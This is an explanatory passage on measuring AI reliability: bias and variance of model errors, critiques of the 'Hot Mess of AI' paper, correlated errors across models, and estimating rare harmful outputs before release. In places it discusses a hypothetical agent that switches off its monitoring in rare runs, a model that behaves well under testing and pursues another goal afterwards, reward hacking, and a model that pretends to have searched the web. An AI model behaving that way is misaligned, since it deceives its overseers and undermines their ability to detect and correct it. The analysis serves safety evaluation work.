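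The airline writes the agent's standing instructions, so it can optimise them. But customers write the messages, so the airline should test the instructions on real messages, including their typos. Staff who know its products should decide which messages ask for the same thing.

An operator can also have the model restate a question in several ways before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA, and six of seven models gave more correct answers. But the models also declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its rate of wrong answers barely changed.

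## Consistent mistakes and random mistakes

Sampling, rewording and server load all make a model's results vary, but a model can also be wrong in the same way every time. One airline agent might misread the refund policy for tickets with several legs and refuse every such refund. Another might understand the policy and still refuse one valid refund in ten, at random. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error "bias" and the random part "variance".

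### Splitting a model's error

Researchers traditionally measure bias and variance by training many models with the same recipe and comparing them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the split to repeated runs of one fixed model. For each question, they take the model's average answer over many runs. The squared bias is the squared distance between that average and the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between a single run and the average answer. Together they make up the whole error:

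error = squared bias + variance.

We can measure the distance between two answers to a four-option question by writing each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that chooses B gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so a wrong answer has an error of 2 and a right answer an error of 0. Statisticians call this error the Brier score.

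A model that always chooses B has an error of 2. Every run matches its average answer, so the error is all bias. A model that chooses uniformly at random is wrong three-quarters of the time, so its error is 1.5. Its average answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The squared distance from that average to the correct answer is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so the bias is 0.75. Each run is at the same squared distance from the average, so the variance is also 0.75.

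Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error.

| Behaviour on one question | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses B (wrong) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses uniformly at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
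| Right 90% of the time, otherwise any wrong option | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The two models that are right 90% of the time get nearly the same score, although one of them makes the same mistake every time it fails. Both models' average answers are close to correct, so a rare mistake is far from the average and counts almost entirely as variance, even if it is always the same mistake.

On a task that an agent either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the within-task variance divided by the failure rate. This ratio equals the chance that the agent would pass a task on a new run after just failing it. That chance is 0 for Model A, which always fails the same 40 tasks, and 0.6 for Model B, which passes each task 60% of the time.

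### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in mid-2025, along with the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU), real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the exams, they put ten different sets of example questions before each question and ran each version three times, so the variance comes from the prompt as well as from sampling. In the main exam results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, so they could express doubt without switching answers between runs. Those results use a logarithmic measure of error, but the Brier score showed the same pattern.

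In every model and task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign of uncertainty in the model rather than the reason its answers vary.

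Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the fall on easy questions, though Hägele and colleagues assume the keys are correct. A faulty key causes consistent failures, which count as bias. As larger models solve the other easy questions, these failures make up more of the remaining error.

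Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern on short factual questions. They took 15 random samples and one greedy answer per question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 responses meant the same thing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. With one Llama model, an error detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing.

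Two other results in *The Hot Mess of AI* link greater ability to more incoherence, but neither comes from measuring a real assistant. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained tiny models, the largest with about 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. In the other, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

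### The prediction about accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of very capable AI systems on hard tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. They accept that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal.

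The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a ratio doesn't show how large either of its parts is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would still be a better situation, because a model that pursued an unwanted goal would not pursue the same one in every run.

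That reply does not follow from the definition. Suppose an agent behaves well in 99% of runs and switches off its monitoring in the other 1%, always in the same way. Its error-incoherence is 0.99 even though its failures are consistent. RobertM's objection therefore holds, and a high ratio should not reassure anyone about rare failures.

RobertM also points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed. This matters because the paper links bias to wrong goals, while bias on an exam usually comes from missing skills or false beliefs, such as a chemical formula the model misremembers every time.

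Other critics accept that errors scatter more in long runs but question the explanation. One argued that, in any model, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests that agents lose track of early instructions after thousands of tokens of other work. It proposes, but does not run, an experiment that repeats the instructions just before the decision to see whether the failures stop. If they did, developers could fix many of these errors without changing the model's goals.

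The objection about deception is the most serious. RobertM argues that the paper assumes there won't be a model that behaves well while its developers test it and pursues a different goal afterwards. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model fits the framework, since it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome and its failures would count as bias. Sohl-Dickstein is right about the definition, but the model would give good answers throughout the test, so the experiments could not detect that bias, and measurements of this kind can't show that deception is unlikely.

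The two also disagreed about model size. RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that larger models were equally or more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein answered that larger models were less coherent in two of the three main settings, but those two are the survey and the tiny models. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and coherence inconsistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the term "error-incoherence", though its conference listing still has the broader "incoherence".

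These criticisms don't undermine the link between long runs and scattered errors, which RobertM accepts as a fair result. The prediction about accidents has much weaker support because it relies on treating bias in exams and coding as a stand-in for wrong goals.

### Reasoning can also make mistakes more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives five wrong answers to a question, four B and one C, then 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, for a match rate of 0.6. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, eight times per question, with reasoning switched on and off and nothing else about the models changed.

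In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model, the figure rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The models were also right more often. The share of questions they answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of models that were already reasoning. Error-incoherence also counts switches between right and wrong answers as variance, while Althoubi's measure ignores these switches. Reasoning can make a model fail less often but give the same wrong answer more often when it does fail.

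### When voting removes mistakes

Taking a majority vote over several runs removes many random mistakes if they are independent, meaning that a mistake in one run doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each request right on each run, the majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time. If the model instead always fails the same 10% of requests and gets the rest right, accuracy stays at 90% after voting.

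*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for cases in between. If the errors of two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then *N* attempts are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. For repeated runs of pass/fail tasks, ρ is the intraclass correlation. GPT-5's value of 0.63 on the hardest GAIA questions would make eight runs worth about 1.5. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide to majority votes.

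In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single call, because the runs often misread a scene in the same way.

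Combining models from different developers may not avoid this, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies.

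Later studies also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may have come from giving weak models an equal vote. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. The rate predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models was about 0.1%.

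Models can make the same errors without influencing or resembling one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Whatever their cause, shared errors make it harder for a company to correct mistakes by having models vote. Human programmers make shared errors too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification and the programs still had many failures in common.

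Open questions leave more room for models to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave a self-consistent wrong answer. Checking answers with a second model can therefore be useful even when rerunning the first would not be.

To use voting, the operator must also be able to wait before acting. Hägele and colleagues note that voting is often impractical for agents, because actions in the world can be hard to undo.

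### Mistakes that affect every customer at once

Consistent mistakes are easier to find and contain than random ones. If an agent always refuses refunds for tickets with several legs, a single run of a test that includes such a ticket is enough to find the mistake, and staff can handle those tickets until an engineer fixes the problem.

However, a consistent mistake affects every copy of the model until someone notices it. Suppose an airline changes its baggage rules and receives 1,000 requests about them in a day. If the agent makes an independent mistake on 10% of requests, it will make about 100 errors, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If there is instead a 10% chance that the agent misreads the new rules altogether, it will make either no errors or 1,000. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but the airline can plan for 100 errors a day much more easily than for a small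 chance of 1,000.

The same thing can happen across companies. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent and random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so the agreement may not all have been error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the models ranked applicants independently.

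### How low variance can favour a model that is reliably wrong

Lowering a model's variance can make its answers worse. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in 40% of runs and wrongly chooses B in the other 60%. Its error is 1.2, of which 0.72 is bias and 0.48 is variance. If the operator takes the majority answer from a very large number of runs, it will almost always be B. The variance then falls to almost zero, but the error rises to almost 2.

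Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, observed this with two small, older models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Taking a vote over 64 runs instead of using a single run lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. Hägele and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging o4-mini's probabilities instead of counting votes, which reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged.

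Choosing a model only for its lower variance can involve the same trade-off. Suppose an airline is comparing two models. One always refuses valid refund requests for tickets with several legs, which make up 10% of the airline's requests. The other has a 95% chance of handling any given request correctly.

| Measure | Always fails on tickets with several legs | Right 95% of the time on every request |
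|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.81 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs | 90% | 99.3% |

The rule selects the model that fails twice as often and that voting can't improve. That model could still be the better choice if the airline sent those tickets to staff, but it would first have to find the problem by comparing the model's decisions with airline policy.

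Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises a related worry about regulation. A company may approve a model once and then update it several times, and the outputs can drift steadily away from the truth while remaining consistent with each other. Kinne is developing a commercial method for detecting such drift and gives no measurements of how common it is in language models. Her warning is sound for any check that measures only consistency. It applies less to *The Hot Mess of AI*, where bias would increase if a model moved away from the correct answers. However, bias can be measured this way only on tasks with known answers.

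## Rare harmful outputs

Within-task variance and error-incoherence depend on how often a model fails and how its failures are distributed across tasks, but not on how much damage each failure does. They therefore don't measure tail risk, which is the probability and size of rare, severe failures. To measure tail risk, a company has to quantify the loss from each outcome, such as the cost of compensating a customer.

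### Two models with the same mean and variance

Suppose an airline is comparing two agents. Model F costs the airline either nothing or $20 on each request, with equal probability. Model G costs it about $9 on 99% of requests and about $109.50 on the other 1%. Both cost $10 on average. Model F's losses are always $10 away from the average, so its variance is 10², or 100. Most of Model G's losses are about $1 below the average and a few are about $99.50 above it, so its variance is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99.5², which is also about 100.

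A quantile is the level that a given share of losses does not exceed. The 99% quantile is $20 for Model F but only $9 for Model G, because Model G's large losses lie just beyond the cut-off. The average of the worst 1% of losses, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, includes these large losses.

| Measure of loss | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $10 | $10 |
| Variance | 100 | 100 |
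| 99% quantile | $20 | $9 |
| Average of the worst 1% | $20 | $109.50 |
| Average of the worst 5% | $20 | $29.10 |
| Average of the worst 10% | $20 | $19.05 |

Model G looks worse if the airline averages less than about the worst 9% of losses, and better if it averages more. An airline that can easily absorb a loss of $109.50 has no reason to avoid Model G. If the rare loss were a leaked customer database, the average of the worst 1% would matter far more than the variance.

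### Choosing models by stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance compares two models without singling out one share of the losses. A model has first-order dominance over another if its loss is no higher at any quantile, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should choose it. Second-order dominance requires only that the average of the model's worst losses is no higher, whatever share of the losses the company counts as worst. Anyone who is averse to risk should choose a model that meets this condition. That share can be 100%, so a dominant model's overall average can't be higher either. Neither Model F nor Model G dominates the other in either sense.

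Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing language models by dominance, and pointed out that the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, can contradict dominance. Suppose one model costs $10 on every request, while another costs $10 on 90% of requests and nothing on the rest. The second model is the better choice because it never costs more and sometimes costs less. But its mean cost is $9 and its standard deviation is $3, so a company that adds the two gets $12, compared with $10 for the first model, and wrongly chooses the first.

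Outright dominance is hard to establish from a limited sample, so Nitsure and colleagues use a less strict measure. For each pair of models, they calculate the share of the gap between the two sets of results that favours the second model, from 0 (the first model dominates) to 1 (the second does). They then rank the models by their average score against all the others.

They tried this on about 5,000 instructions, scoring each response with a combination of eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came sixth when they ranked models by how often each one beat the others, but close to last when they ranked them by dominance, because its worst responses were so poor. The worst 1% of 5,000 responses is 50 responses, so this ranking reflects fairly common failures. A one-in-a-million failure would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing in the test.

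### The arithmetic of rare failures

If each of a million requests has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the model will give one harmful reply on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a model fails on average once per million requests, a million requests have a 37% chance of producing no failures and a 26% chance of producing two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to explain why rare failures matter, but gives the chance of at least one failure as about 1, which is the expected number of failures. With a billion requests, the expected number is 1,000 and at least one failure is practically certain.

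Tests without failures give only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent tests is (1 − *r*)^*N*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*N*, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. The upper limit on the rate is then about 0.11%, which would still allow more than 1,000 cases in a million runs. The paper also cites the official safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. A reader needs to know the number of samples to judge how high the true rate could be. Showing that a rate is below one in a million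 would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Ten thousand runs of one prompt do not test the other prompts customers will write, and failures may cluster on a few inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A test that left out that value would miss most of the failures, however many runs it included. The clustering is partly a result of the method, because the answers were majority votes, which had already removed many random mistakes.

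### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how often models give harmful replies to requests they should refuse. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without wording designed to get around refusals. Each of five open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A small language model judged the replies.

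| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests with 1,000 samples each. The other three models kept the same rank.

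The 74% is the share of requests for which at least one of Llama-3.1-8B's 10,000 replies was harmful, not the chance that a single reply is harmful. Like pass@k, the figure can rise but not fall as the number of samples grows. It matters for a widely used service, where 10,000 people may each ask for the same thing once.

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the figure considerably. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful reply to 63% of requests. The 17.9% figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. Even if every reply it flagged for Olmo was harmless, it made only about 2 mistakes per 100,000 replies, assuming the mistakes were spread evenly across requests. But the judge may make more mistakes with models that refuse in a different style.

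All five models are small and none reasons at length before answering, so the percentages can't be applied to today's leading assistants.

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is wasteful when harmful replies are rare, because nearly every sample is harmless. In importance sampling, the tester samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then reweights the samples.

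For one request, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model writes the reply *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered copy writes it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With *k* replies from the copy, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the real model is

(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the *k* replies.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful reply, which the real model writes once in 10,000 samples and the copy writes half the time. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. In 500 samples from the real model, the tester would see no harmful reply 95% of the time.

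Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling. This comparison is weakest for the rarest harmful replies, because it excluded requests for which direct sampling found none. If the true probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples contain one on average and none 37% of the time. For one request, they report an estimate of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

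Kim and colleagues used the same formula to choose inputs, testing the troublesome numbers more often and giving each of those tests less weight. In the best case, this required 156 times fewer runs than choosing inputs uniformly.

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered copy can write every harmful reply that the real model can, but in a limited sample the copy may never produce some of them. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting worked well for short pieces of insecure code that could fail in only one way. Its estimates were sometimes far off for longer code that could fail in several ways, because the copy did not always produce all of those failures. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

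### How rewording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them harder to refuse. The estimated chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Even if the other 24 paraphrases never drew a harmful reply, someone who picked one of the 25 at random would get one about 1.1% of the time.

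They checked the pattern by directly sampling 100 replies to each of 100 requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These gaps are larger than a typical paraphrase would produce because they come from picking the worst of 25 wordings. Some paraphrases are also requests for something milder. For example, one original request was about how to beat up a neighbour without leaving evidence, but its paraphrase mentions only a physical confrontation and avoiding detection. Still, the gaps are large enough that a low estimate for one wording gives little assurance about another.

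### Extrapolating from a test to a deployment

Even if testers know the exact risk of every request in a test, a deployed model will receive many more requests, some of them riskier. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of *n* new requests has a harm probability above a given threshold as 1 − *F*^*n*, where *F* is the share of requests at or below that threshold. If *F* is 99.9%, for example, the chance for 1,000 requests is 63%.

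With *F* estimated from 30% of the paraphrases, the formula predicted the other 70% well. But paraphrases of the same request appeared in both groups, so this tested new wordings more than new requests. The formula also needs an estimate of how many requests exceed the threshold, and a small test may not contain any.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address that problem with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first estimate the probability *p* that each test request produces the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier requests. Under fairly general conditions, the theory predicts that the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, in which

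log(share of requests above a score) ≈ *a* × score + *b*.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On the extended line, the riskiest of *n* requests should score about −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then convert this score back to a probability.

In the following hypothetical example, the score rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of requests, so a tester can forecast the last two rows from the first two.

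| Number of requests | Highest score | Chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.3 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | −1.7 | 0.4% |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, which were large commercial models, unlike those in Angell and colleagues' study. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

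The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

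Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75% were right about whether any request would produce the keyword more than half the time.

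### When the assumptions fail

The forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. This was true in the misuse experiments, where one model wrote all the requests about a substance from the same instruction. Requests from real users are more varied. Suppose an especially risky kind of request makes up 0.1% of all requests. A test of 250 requests has a 78% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 2,050 requests has an 87% chance of containing at least one. A line through the test scores can't reflect a kind of request that was not in the test.

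Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic messages that real people had sent to a chatbot. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Real messages are a harder test than requests written to one instruction, so this result is a serious warning for companies that want to use such forecasts, although the first word is a crude measure of harm.

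The scores may also fail to follow a straight line, even if the test is representative. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its scores follow the line more closely. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models write extremely long replies, which are expensive but not dangerous, using artificial prompts generated from the vocabularies of different models. One NVIDIA model produced at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of the prompts from one source and 0.9% of those from another. For two leading commercial models from earlier in 2026, at their highest tested reasoning settings, the estimates were 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and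 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues warn that such figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Jones and colleagues simulated people whose requests did not depend on earlier replies, but a real attacker can see which wordings come closest to working and write more like them. The attacker's next 1,000 requests may therefore be far riskier than 1,000 random ones. The judge's errors can also distort the forecast, because the line depends on only ten scores and a few misclassified replies can change its slope.

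### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared similar forecasts with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and used those rates as forecasts, without extrapolating to rarer events.

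For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. But where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the test system and the live service. If the two had matched, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

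The same automated grader counted misbehaviour before and after release, so a kind of harm it failed to recognise would be missing from both counts. The forecast would still look accurate.

The method also uses too few conversations to reliably catch the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. That still wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new tool if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use the tool.

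## Whether a release decision should weigh variance or rare failures

The case for adding a variance or rare-failure rule to a release decision has three premises: average accuracy leaves out facts that affect how much harm a model does, testers can measure those facts before release, and setting limits on the measurements would stop bad releases with acceptable drawbacks.

### If every harm has a price

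The first premise is clearly true, because accuracy counts every failure alike. But a critic can accept this and still see no need for a separate rule. A developer can calculate the average loss per request by assigning a severity to every harm, including harm to people outside the company, multiplying each severity by the harm's probability, and adding the results. The model with the lowest average loss does the least harm in the long run, however its failures are spread, and the average already includes rare disasters, weighted by their severity.

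This objection is right for a large company with many small, independent losses. Models F and G both cost the airline an average of $10 per request, although Model G occasionally caused aloss of $109.50. Over a million requests, either model would cost about $10 million, typically to within about $10,000, so the airline has no reason to prefer one of them.

Long chains of steps are a reason to test complete tasks, not a reason to limit variance. Suppose an airline's agent needs 100 steps to rebook a tour group and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole task without an error only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. With the same 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 99% of tasks if all its errors fell in the same few tasks, and none if every task contained exactly one error. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to how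 many tasks the agent completes. The airline can still base its decision on an average if it puts a monetary value on the outcome of each complete task and averages over tasks.

Some losses grow faster than the number of errors. In the earlier airline example, customers send 1,000 requests a day about new baggage rules. One agent makes independent mistakes on 10% of them, and another has a 10% chance each day of getting them all wrong. Suppose staff can correct 150 errors a day at $10 each, and every further error costs $50 because a passenger misses a flight. The first agent's errors cost about $1,000 a day. The second agent's errors cost nothing on most days and $44,000 on a bad one, for an average of $4,400 a day.

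Average loss ranks these two agents correctly only if the airline calculates the cost of the whole day's errors together. If it multiplies an error rate by a cost per error, it gets $1,000 for both. The more consistent agent does more damage, so this example supports a limit on severe losses and is evidence against a rule that favors low variance.

A very large loss may also be more than the company can pay. If an airline worth $100 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the average harm is $1 million but the airline's average loss is only $100,000. A company that considers only its own losses will take too much risk, so regulators have a reason to set limits on severe failures.

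Variance itself matters most when people in the same situation deserve the same treatment. If an airline's agent approves a certain refund with probability *p*, two customers with identical claims get different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the within-task variance. Suppose each pair of different decisions costs the airline $50 in complaints. The average cost across all pairs of identical claims is then $24 at an approval rate of 60% and $9 at 90%. This cost is zero if the agent wrongly refuses everyone, so the airline has to add it to the cost of wrong decisions.

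Planning is a weaker reason to limit variance. If a run costs $1 on average with a standard deviation of $2, then 10,000 independent runs cost $10,000 on average with a standard deviation of $200, which a company can easily budget for. Variation in cost and time matters more to someone who pays for a single run, or to a customer who has to wait for an unusually long one.

The average-loss rule is hardest to apply to rare harms, because nobody knows their probabilities. Suppose a leak of the customer database would cost $10 million, and the airline expects a million requests a year. The average annual loss is $100,000 if the chance of a leak is one in 100 million per request, and $10 million if it is one in a million. A test of 3,000 runs without a leak is compatible with both rates, and with much higher ones. The airline would do better to deny the agent access to the full database, which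 limits the loss whatever the rate is.

The objection therefore defeats a general rule against variance. Variance should count mainly when similar cases deserve similar treatment or when a single attempt has to succeed. The objection is much weaker against a separate limit on severe failures, because a company can't average over harms if it has no way to estimate their probabilities.

### What the Princeton study measured

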